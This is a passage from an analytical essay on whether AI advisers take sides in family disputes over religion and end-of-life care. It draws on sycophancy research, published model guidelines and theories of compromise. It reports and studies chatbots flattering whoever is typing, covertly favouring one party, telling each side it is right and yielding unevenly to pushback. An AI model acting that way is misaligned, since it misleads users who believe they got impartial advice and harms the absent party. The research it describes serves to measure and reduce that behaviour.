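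Munby published his values along with his decision, so a father who thinks the court sided against him can point to the paragraph that states them. *Secular values and sacred rights* (2013) finds a tension between the court's stated neutrality and its use of majority standards, but also welcomes how clearly Munby identified the values he applied. If an adviser hides such values, or has never noticed them, the losing party has no stated values to dispute.

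*Covert siding* means favouring one party's framework in substance while appearing neutral. A chatbot can do this without bad intentions. It might tell the couple: "You both clearly love her. As she is too young to decide, it may be wise to keep her options open for now." The first sentence is balanced, but the second decides in Daniel's favour, for Daniel's reasons. The chatbot could as easily say: "Since faith means so much to one of you and the other has no religious objection, the congregation's school may be a natural compromise." This treats Daniel's conviction about his daughter's freedom as a lack of conviction. A chatbot that says "I think Daniel is right, because I put her future freedom first" also takes sides, but does so openly.

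One test is to swap the parents' beliefs, so that Daniel is the believer and Ruth the secular parent, and ask again with nothing else changed. If the adviser now backs a different school, it was favoring the mother, the father or whoever was typing. An adviser that always prefers freedom to duty would still pass this version of the test, because it would back the secular parent both times.

A tester can catch that adviser by swapping the positions within the dispute. In one version, the girl already attends the public school and Ruth wants to move her. In the other, she attends the congregation's school and Daniel wants to move her. An adviser who tells Ruth that a settled child should stay put, but tells Daniel that a change might do the girl good, is favouring his framework. Chatbots give varying answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each version many times. Even then, a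 difference in the answers does not prove favouritism. If leaving a strict community really is harder than joining one, as the court heard in *Re G*, the adviser may have a good reason to treat the two versions differently.

Another test is to ask each party whether the adviser has stated their view as they would state it. Ruth might accept "Ruth believes God has given her a duty to raise her daughter in the faith" but reject "Ruth's faith is very important to her", because the same could be said of a hobby. Daniel might reject "Daniel isn't religious" for a similar reason. Passing this test is not enough to show that an adviser hasn't taken sides. Munby wrote with some care about communities in which religious law governs every part of life, but still ruled against the father. A fair adviser can also fail the test, because people can reject a fair summary in the hope of getting a more flattering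 one.

Another test is whether the adviser could disclose its reasons to both parties. A chatbot that privately tells each parent they are right fails, because the parents could compare its answers. The test should cover the reasons behind the advice, but not everything said in confidence. If Mark has privately admitted that he is exhausted, the adviser may keep that from Ana, as long as it isn't secretly steering her because of it. Munby would pass because he published his reasons, so this test detects concealment rather than side-taking. It is also less reliable for a language model than for a judge, since a model's explanation of its advice may not match what produced it. The swap tests avoid this problem because they compare only the answers.

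### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use them in training. In November 2025, Anthropic described its efforts to train Claude in "political even-handedness", which included giving competing viewpoints equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025). In Patten's terms, this is neutrality of treatment.

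*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) applies the idea beyond politics. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on both sides of deep moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive issues. It should also be able to argue for a view it doesn't hold in terms that people who do hold it would recognise, which is close to asking Ruth whether the adviser has stated her view properly. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. Claude could therefore correct Daniel about the congregation's science lessons without telling him whose duty comes first. Recognising when to be reticent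 is harder, because a question about where to send a six-year-old is less obviously divisive than one about abortion and may look like an ordinary request for parenting advice.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five core values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning in the new text against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. In March, OpenAI had explained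 in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level.

These rules mainly protect the person typing. If Ruth is alone with ChatGPT, respect for her choices doesn't protect Daniel. He has to rely on another of the five values, care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. According to the headings listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an early-2025 version of the Model Spec made assuming an objective point of view a "user-level" default. Users can still override defaults of that rank under the October version. If objectivity remains one of them, Ruth can tell ChatGPT to argue only her side, and Daniel may never find out.

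The emphasis on agency could also favour Daniel. Both parents can probably accept an adviser that strengthens their own ability to choose. But a model that also aims to strengthen their daughter's ability to choose has adopted one of Munby's objectives, which is what Ruth and Daniel disagree about.

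## How AI advisers take sides without saying so

Anthropic and OpenAI can write even-handedness into their documents and still release models that favour one parent. A sycophantic model agrees with whoever is typing, so Ruth and Daniel can each end up thinking it is on their side. A model can also favour one parent because of its *default values*, the moral considerations it stresses when nobody has told it which to use. If those defaults are strong, the model may lean the same way in every family.

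Suppose Ruth, alone, describes the quarrel to the chatbot as she sees it. It might reply, "You're not being unreasonable. Your faith matters deeply to you, and it sounds as though Daniel hasn't really heard that." Daniel, asking separately, might read, "Wanting her to make up her own mind is a loving instinct. It sounds as though Ruth has left little room for it." Neither reply recommends a school, but in each the chatbot tells one parent something about the other that it could not know, and neither parent sees what the other was told.

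Now suppose they ask together, and the chatbot answers, "The best school is the one where she feels cared for, does well and can become her own person. Why not visit both and see where she seems happiest?" This advice could even lead them to choose the congregation's school, but it considers only care, well-being and personal freedom, and leaves out Ruth's belief that God requires something of her. If the girl prefers the public school because of its playground, the decision will go against Ruth on the basis of a standard she never accepted.

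### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of requests for personal guidance measured how often Claude was sycophantic. An automatic classifier, itself a Claude model, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The analysis found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Ruth's question involves both subjects. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because people ask about them so often that they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total.

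People also pushed back on Claude more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in other domains (15% on average). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic thinks that staying neutral is harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic when the user objects and the model has only one side of the story. The figures don't prove that pushback caused the sycophancy, since people may object most in emotional disputes where Claude would have been sycophantic anyway.

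Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Sweet Talkers*. They gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 300 romantic problems, each worded eight ways, and followed every reply with a short challenge such as "Are you sure?" In their second replies, the models accepted more of the user's assumptions and endorsed the user's moral stance more often, though Gemini's endorsements rose much less. Phrasing the problem as a statement, a question or a command made no systematic difference, but wording that presupposed the user was right had more influence. This suggests that Ruth gains little by asking politely if her question already assumes she is right.

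Anthropic modelled its synthetic training scenarios on the ways people had pushed back on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail. It then tested new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which made it harder to change course because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in the relationship tests, and it improved in other domains too.

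One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the retraining caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company had no copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios for comparison. The classifier can also make mistakes, and staff checked only a small part of its grading by hand. Another problem for couples is that the classifier rated frankness towards the user but did not directly rate fairness to the absent partner. A reply that bluntly told Ruth to stop imposing her religion on a child might score well for frankness while taking Daniel's side completely.

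### The same quarrel told from both sides

Giving a model both sides of a quarrel can show whether it is judging the dispute or agreeing with whoever tells the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELEPHANT* to measure social sycophancy, their term for excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person wants to keep up. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. They took 1,591 posts in which voters had found the writer not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models to judge each narrator, using only the forum's labels for "at fault" and "not at fault".

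Each story is paired with a retelling, and a model's rate is the share of pairs in which it clears both narrators. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of conflicts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and the small open model Llama 3 8B in 68%.

The results were worse when the models could write freely. On average they accepted both narrators' descriptions of the situation in 76% of conflicts, and GPT-5 did so in 81%, although it had been fairly consistent in its one-word verdicts. Accepting each person's description is probably the greater danger for Ruth and Daniel, because neither is likely to ask the chatbot who is at fault, but both will describe the quarrel in their own terms. If Ruth writes that Daniel "wants to keep our daughter from God", a reply that treats this as fact accepts much of her case.

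The human judgements that developers use for training seem to be part of the cause. In collections of paired answers to advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. Training can compound this small difference. Rewriting the user's story in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be asking for approval, had little effect on the verdicts. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, and Llama 3.3 70B did so about as often as before.

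Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters repeated the test on newer models, using 1,000 of the paired conflicts (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). They sent each conflict through both the consumer app, which Ruth would use, and the interface for software developers. The table shows the share of conflicts in which each model cleared both people.

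| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides far more often in the app than through the developer interface. Companies give their apps extra instructions, often to make them sound warm and supportive, which may explain the gap. However, the experiment couldn't isolate the cause, and DeepSeek's app did better than its developer interface. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on developer interfaces, so those studies may well understate how much sycophancy users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini see.

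When tested through the developer interface, the newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored about as well as the same companies' earlier models, so a year of releases had brought no clear improvement on this test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 came before Anthropic's retraining, and the comparison doesn't cover Opus 4.7 or later models. Klem and Peters also switched off or minimised extended reasoning wherever they could control it. Reasoning may help, since Alexis Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem before it answers, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*.

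The two-sided test has a weakness that matters for moral disputes. Telling both people they did nothing wrong is inconsistent only if one of them must be at fault, and the models couldn't answer "neither". GPT-4o's retellings may also have made the wrongdoers sound better than they were. Neither Ruth nor Daniel has done anything wrong, so a chatbot that told them both so would be telling the truth. It would be sycophantic if it told each that their own view should prevail, but the test doesn't measure that.

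### How agreeable advice affects the person who gets it

Sycophancy would matter less if people saw through it. Much of the team behind the Reddit test also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit's voters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o hadn't, then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disagreed with it. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to agree or to disagree with them.

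People who got the agreeable version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. That 10% drop is about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it is the best guide to what might happen to Ruth, because those participants were talking about their own lives. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

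Warnings and changes of tone did little to protect people. The replies had much the same effect whether they sounded warm or machine-like. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI rather than a person had written them, but those replies influenced them just as much. Participants also rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return. A company that trains its model on users' ratings therefore has a commercial reason to keep it agreeable.

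Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people less willing to make amends and how much came from disapproval making them more willing. A group that received neutral replies would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. A chatbot that tells Ruth only that this is a hard situation and her feelings make sense may leave her thinking that it agrees with her.

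She may also think the AI judged fairly. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the one experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who saw their adviser as objective were swayed more. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic models' replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If the reply leaves out Daniel's reasons, she has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

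These experiments measured what people intended to do right after one exchange, in conflicts where many of them had behaved badly. Ruth and Daniel's disagreement over schools is different, because neither owes the other an apology. But they have to keep talking until they choose a school, and that becomes harder if each has spent the week consulting a chatbot that made them surer of themselves.

### The values that models bring with them

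A model that never flattered anyone could still favour one side through the reasons it habitually gives. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons given by ten models with those of human commenters, using 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and 51,776 human judgements. The posts were reworded so that the models would be less likely to recognise them. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had and explained each judgement. Software then identified the values in all these explanations and sorted them into 60 kinds.

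Nine of the ten values that people mentioned most often were also in the models' top ten, but the models' mentions were far more concentrated. The models' top ten made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Autonomy, care and well-being together made up nearly 46% for the models and under 12% for people. These three values are the grounds given in the invented reply about visiting both schools.

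The models also matched human verdicts least closely on disputed questions. They agreed with the commenters when nearly all of them reached the same verdict. But when the commenters split about evenly, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, because these models tended to repeat a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A couple who asked such a model about a disputed question could easily mistake its consistent answer for a consensus.

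About thirty different commenters naturally mention more values than one model asked thirty times, even if each commenter is as narrow as the model. The comparison is still useful because families who might once have consulted thirty different aunts and ministers can now all consult the same model. But Reddit's commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, and they may include few people who reason as Ruth does. The models are also at least a year old.

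These figures suggest that a model will often turn Ruth's claim into one about her rights or feelings. She might welcome the support, but Daniel has rights and feelings too, and once the argument is about those, her duty no longer limits what the parents may consider. The figures don't prove that models favour secular parents, because they count mentions of autonomy without showing whose autonomy it is. It could be the daughter's, which suits Daniel, but a chatbot talking to Ruth alone could as easily tell her that she has every right to raise her child as she sees fit.

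Russo and colleagues widened the range by giving the models sets of values that people had raised in similar dilemmas. This brought the models' judgements 64% closer to people's. But it gives a couple the mixture of values typical of Reddit, which differs from what Ruth and Daniel believe.

Models may also leave loyalty out of their judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the crime ranged from minor to critical. Each prompt asked whether it was right to report the offender, whether people do so, or whether the model itself would.

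When asked what was right or what they would do, the models chose to report in more than 90% of cases on average. When asked what people do, they predicted that people would report only about half the time and attributed silence largely to loyalty. So they could describe how family ties influence people, but gave those ties little weight in their own decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* calls this approach "culturally selective", since in many communities a person's duties depend on their relationship to the other person.

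The experiment concerned crimes rather than family advice, and a language model has no brother to protect, so its answer to "Do you report it?" may not predict what it would tell someone who does. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot could fail Ana while appearing to understand her. If she writes that a daughter doesn't do this to her mother, the chatbot might describe her feelings well and then recommend a course that gives that duty no weight.

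### Do models rank their values?

The phrase "default values" suggests that a model ranks its values, as Ruth does when she puts duty first. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models do this. A model read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse one. Each description violated a different one of seven moral principles: authority, care for people's bodies, care for their feelings, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity.

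Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders at six levels of severity, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. With five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick), there were 60 sets in all.

Choices can follow a ranking only if they are *transitive*. If a model rates disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect for authority, it must also rate disloyalty worse than disrespect. Because models answer with probabilities, the researchers counted a set of choices as fitting a ranking if, for every pair of wrongs, the model picks the higher-ranked one as worse with a probability of at least 0.5. The set fits decisively if that probability is at least 0.9 for every pair. Suppose a model rates disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse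 than disloyalty, each with probability 0.6. No ranking fits these choices, because disloyalty would have to rank both above and below disrespect.

Thirty-six of the 60 sets fitted some ranking. Only eight fitted one decisively, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers found that only 13 sets fitted the alternative explanation, that a model switches between several consistent rankings.

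Each model judged the same pairs of wrongs in both orders at each of the six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 resulting comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. In one case, physical harm went from the most serious wrong in Grok's ranking to the second-least serious. Sanctity, the principle closest to Ana's conviction about her mother's life, moved the most. It was the worst principle to violate in some rankings and the least bad in others.

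When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers it came from. An average can therefore describe a model's general tendency without predicting the advice a particular couple will get. If order affects advice as it affected these choices, the advice might favor Ruth simply because her reasons came first in the message.

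The researchers had switched off reasoning in all five models, and reasoning models may be steadier. They left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the probabilities they needed. The wrongs in each set also weren't equally serious, so physical harm may have ranked high partly because its examples were worse. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation. But people soon learn to discount advice from a friend who changes her mind this easily, while a chatbot's user usually sees one confident answer and has no reason to ask again with the names swapped.

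The language of the question could add to the problem, although the evidence is thinner. Klem and Peters cite earlier work that found sycophancy differed between Arabic and English. The original two-sided Reddit test and the study of witnesses to crimes used English prompts, so neither shows whether Ana would get the same advice in Spanish as Mark gets in English. A tester who swaps the siblings' positions should also swap their languages.

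### Is a model with stable values more honest?

A chatbot with firm values is more honest than one that flatters everybody, and someone might reasonably prefer it. Ruth and Daniel would get the same answer from it however they asked. They could compare what it told them, work out which way it leans and allow for that, as the parents in *Re G* could once the judge had written down his standard. A flattering chatbot would tell each of them they were right, leaving both with the false belief that an impartial outsider was on their side.

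Some evidence suggests that firm values reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues trained separate models to favour honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust, and all of them became less likely to tell both sides of a Reddit conflict that they were not at fault. The model trained on responsibility did so least often, in 23% of conflicts. This result is encouraging but also worrying for developers, because a model trained to put responsibility first may stop agreeing with each parent in turn and start agreeing with the same kind of parent every time. That change would look like pure improvement on a test that counts only contradictory verdicts.

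A model can also be consistent without being open about its values. It could give every family the same reply about visiting both schools without disclosing how that reply weighs Ruth's argument. An honest version would read, "I'm putting her happiness and freedom first. I'm not treating a religious duty as settling the matter, and Ruth may think I should." But a model whose priorities depend on which option came first can't truthfully claim to have a stable ranking.

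The contrast between stable values and sycophancy is also less sharp than it looks. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models for their own positions on 78 moral dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then asked again after showing each model an argument for a different position. When the new position was one or two steps away, the models typically moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7% to 24%. In 157 trials at this range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the new position.

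If the same thing happens in family advice, sycophancy won't favour both parents equally. Suppose a model starts out closer to Daniel's view than to Ruth's. It might move as much as half of the way towards Daniel when he pushes back, but no more than a quarter of the way towards Ruth when she does. Each parent would see the model move towards them and might conclude that it was treating them alike. This is an inference from written arguments about other dilemmas, and other models may start closer to Ruth. But it means testers need to check how far a model moves towards each side, as well as whether it moves.

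An adviser that never changed its advice would be no better. If Daniel mentions that other children at the public school have been bullying his daughter, the adviser should reconsider, and it should give the same news equal weight if it comes from Ruth. The advice should change when the facts change, but not merely because a different person is speaking.

Using the user's own values isn't always sycophantic either. Ruth may ask how to tell Daniel about her duty without sounding as if she is giving orders. The chatbot can answer entirely within her faith, just as a secular friend could help her draft the letter. But it misleads her if it adds that she is right and Daniel is being selfish, because she asked for help with her side and will come away believing that the chatbot judged the whole argument.

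## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

Ruth and Daniel could choose a school without settling what a parent owes to God. Suppose they agree to send their daughter to the congregation's school until she is eleven, and then to decide again with her. Each parent could accept this plan because of a truce, a shared principle, a practical judgement or a willingness to make sacrifices. Their reasons affect how long the plan is likely to last.

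### Truces and shared principles

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens' religions and philosophies conflict. One possibility is a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because breaking it would do that side more harm than good. His example is a treaty between two rival states, drafted so that neither would benefit from violating it. Both states remain ready to pursue their own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. They agree only on the terms, and each keeps its beliefs and postpones the goals it can't achieve now.

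An *overlapping consensus* is agreement on a principle that each party endorses for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagined three groups of citizens who all support the same basic liberties. One group's religion teaches that faith must be free. Another follows a secular philosophy of freedom, such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no complete philosophy, but thinks the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

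Rawls distinguished a truce from a consensus by asking what a group would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Toleration between them was therefore a truce, or modus vivendi, which either side would abandon once it was strong enough. A group in an overlapping consensus would continue to support toleration, because its support never depended on the balance of power. Daniel can apply this test by asking whether he would keep to the plan if he knew a court would give him the public school tomorrow.

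People who join an overlapping consensus give up the hope that everyone will unite around their own doctrine, but they can still claim that it is true. Critics objected that Rawls's idea implied indifference to truth, and he replied that the agreement neither asserts nor denies any religious or philosophical view. But he admitted that if someone insists that salvation is at stake and justifies civil strife, the others may have to deny that it does. Daniel would be in a similar position if Ruth believed that going to the public school would damn their daughter.

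Rawls designed the idea for a society's main institutions, so applying it to a marriage goes beyond its intended use. His account of how a truce can deepen may still be useful here. He conjectured that people who first accept toleration reluctantly come to value what it does for them. They trust one another more as each side keeps its word, and they may revise other beliefs that conflict with the arrangement. This is possible because most people's beliefs fit together only loosely. But Rawls thought the process took generations, so it may be too slow for Ruth and Daniel, who have about twelve years.

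### Agreeing on the case in hand

An *incompletely theorised agreement* is agreement on a particular outcome that leaves the deeper reasons unsettled. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) found that people in legal disputes agree on the result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, and turn to something more specific when an abstract idea divides them. Ruth and Daniel might agree on the congregation's school because the teacher is excellent and their daughter's best friend is going. Both can keep their principles, though neither gets the satisfaction of having theirs prevail.

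Sunstein sees such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. But the agreements may not survive a change of circumstances, because the parties share no principle for deciding what to do next. If the teacher leaves, Ruth and Daniel may have to start again.

A well-known example from medical ethics is the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The US Congress created it in 1974, and it advised on experiments involving fetuses, children, prisoners and others. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, recalled that the eleven commissioners usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes his conclusion that they "could not agree why they agreed". Toulmin recalled that the principles they gave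 to justify their recommendations depended on their own outlooks, such as Catholicism or humanism.

Toulmin partly explained how they managed this in a 2004 interview with HHS, the US health department. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave the commissioners an undoubtedly wicked case to compare others with. They also had examples of research that no sensible person would ban. After a lawyer told a public hearing that all research on young children was unacceptable, the commissioners said they must find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget". Jean Piaget was a Swiss psychologist who studied how children think, largely by watching and questioning them. Reasoning by comparison with settled cases is called casuistry. Toulmin and one of the commissioners, Albert Jonsen, were so struck by it that they wrote a history and defence of the method,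 *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

Their account is incomplete, and both men had a theory to defend. Beauchamp, co-author of a standard textbook on the principles of medical ethics, points out that the Commission also struggled with principles for years. The commissioners eventually agreed on three general ones, which the Belmont Report named: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Toulmin told HHS that they had been too easily satisfied with these and had not thought enough about how to balance them in particular situations. Benjamin classes the Commission's agreement as an overlapping consensus, but Sunstein's term seems to me to fit its recommendations better, because the members agreed on what researchers could do more readily than on any principle behind it.

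The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about human rights in his introduction to UNESCO's collection *Human Rights: Comments and Interpretations* (1949). Someone at a meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

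Maritain, a Catholic, had firm views about why people have rights. He expected the quarrel to resume when people had to decide how rights limit one another, since that depends on which values they put first. The Declaration gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education and everyone the freedom to change religion. Ruth and Daniel could both sign it and be no closer to choosing a school. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) extends his term to agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". He thinks these are crucial to making constitutions, but that living under one requires agreements on particular practices. A couple choosing a school mostly needs agreement on particulars.

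### Giving something up

A *compromise* is a settlement that each party accepts but thinks is worse than its own preferred answer. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* warns against confusing compromise with common ground, because in a classic compromise each side gains by sacrificing something.

Benjamin's example is the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in 1984. People who thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult opposed all such research. Others gave the embryo a much lower status and argued that research could help with infertility, miscarriage and congenital defects. The committee proposed permitting research only in the first 14 days after fertilisation, though some members dissented.

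According to Benjamin, people who accept a compromise like this keep their moral views and may go on trying to persuade the others. They support the rule because they would rather the group agree on one answer than hold out for their own view and leave the group deadlocked. He therefore doesn't consider moral compromise a resolution, strictly speaking. It can fail if one side stops caring about deciding together or decides that it gave up too much.

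Rival states also make concessions to get a treaty, so concessions alone don't make a compromise principled. Benjamin thinks it also takes reasonableness, which he defines as giving fair consideration to other people's reasonable views for their own sake. Daniel meets this standard if he compromises because he thinks Ruth's view deserves some weight in a joint decision, but not if he just wants to avoid an argument. It helps if each parent accepts the other's values as legitimate, even if they don't agree how to rank them. Scholars of deliberation call this meta-consensus.

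Benjamin also argues that people can't reasonably reject a policy that is coherent, acknowledges the disagreement, includes important elements of their own position and respects as many reasonable positions as any workable alternative. He proposed this test for public bodies, but a couple can use it too.

### A school plan with four possible explanations

The table shows how Ruth and Daniel could accept the same plan, with a fresh decision at eleven, on four different grounds.

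| Kind of agreement | Why they accept the plan | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | Each fears doing worse in court | One parent's chances in court improve |
| Overlapping consensus | Both believe a child should know her family's faith but never be forced to profess it. Ruth thinks God wants willing worship, and Daniel thinks belief should be free | One of them abandons the principle, or they find that it doesn't settle the next choice |
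| Incompletely theorised agreement | Both like the teacher and want their daughter to be with her best friend | The teacher or the friend leaves |
| Compromise | Ruth would prefer the school until eighteen and Daniel would prefer the public school from the start, but both want to decide together | One of them feels they have given up too much |

Real parents will probably have several of these reasons at once. Schooling is easier to agree on because the parents can divide their daughter's education by years, or between weekdays and weekends, and can move her if things go badly. Formal bargaining rules can even put numbers on such concessions. A later review is worth less than it seems, though, if the first few years make one answer more likely. If a strict community is harder to leave than to join, as the court heard in *Re G*, Daniel is giving up more than half of what is in dispute, and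 he should know that before he agrees.

### The feeding tube

Ana and Mark have no halfway option, because giving their mother half as much food would seem cruel to both of them. They could keep the tube in for another two months while the doctors became surer of the prognosis, which would help if better evidence might change either sibling's mind. Otherwise, they would face the same choice two months later. They can revisit a decision to keep the tube, but not a decision to remove it once their mother has died.

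No settlement on the tube itself seems to pass Benjamin's test, because removing it leaves out what matters most to Ana and keeping it leaves out what matters most to Mark. Benjamin also describes a procedural compromise, in which people who can't agree on an answer agree on a way of choosing one, such as a vote. This works only if each person would rather lose than leave the question open. Mark might accept a decision by the hospital's ethics committee on those terms. Ana has less reason to, because the tube stays in while they argue.

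They may well share a principle that settles a different question. Both could hold that nobody should leave their mother in pain, Ana because caring for the sick is a sacred duty and Mark because suffering matters most. That overlapping consensus could guide her pain relief but would not resolve their disagreement about the tube.

Comparing cases, as the commissioners did, could take the siblings further. Ana may think feeding could stop if their mother's body no longer absorbed the food, since it would not be nourishing her. Mark may think it should continue if she had a fair chance of speaking again. The doctors can say which case hers resembles. If she can't absorb food, the siblings could agree to stop, Ana because the treatment has become useless and Mark because it prolongs her suffering. That would be an incompletely theorised agreement, and it wouldn't need to cover any future case.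 If she absorbs food well and won't recover, the siblings will still disagree, but they will know exactly where.

A modus vivendi would be a bad basis for this decision. If Ana consented because Mark threatened never to speak to her again, she could not take back her consent once the threat had passed. Both siblings will live with the decision for years, so it matters whether each could still defend it later.

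### Disagreements that come back

Agreements that leave out reasons can hide a dispute that later returns. Benjamin describes a US presidential commission on medical ethics whose staff wanted to say that people had a right to health care. Most commissioners didn't, and the two groups settled on the weaker claim that society had an obligation to provide access. The critic Ronald Bayer argued that this choice took away the language that people badly served by the system could use to make demands. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought the commission should have set out rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose. Benjamin accepts much of this criticism and says committees do better to identify deep differences than to cover them with an empty recommendation.

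But people can leave a disagreement unsettled without hiding it. In 1991 Benjamin served on an ethics committee that drew up principles for allocating donated organs in the United States. The committee gave medical benefit and fairness equal status, and acknowledged that many people's personal morality would rank one above the other. A subcommittee considered whether patients whose drinking had destroyed their livers, but who had since stopped, should compete equally for transplants. After a 3–2 straw vote, it decided it could not answer as a group, and the final document gave the arguments on both sides.

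Ruth and Daniel could likewise write down what they have agreed and what they still dispute. The objection is strongest against vague wording. If they promise only to "respect both traditions", each may think the other has promised more than they have. A plan that specifies the school and the date of the next review makes this misunderstanding less likely, even if it doesn't mention God. Trying to state every reason can also reopen the whole quarrel after a couple has reached an agreement.

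Openly recording a disagreement doesn't help when somebody has to act. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving blood transfusions. The committee gave up on a policy, set out the competing principles and left the decision to each patient and her clinician. Ana and Mark have no one to leave their decision to, because their mother can't decide for herself.

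### Integrity

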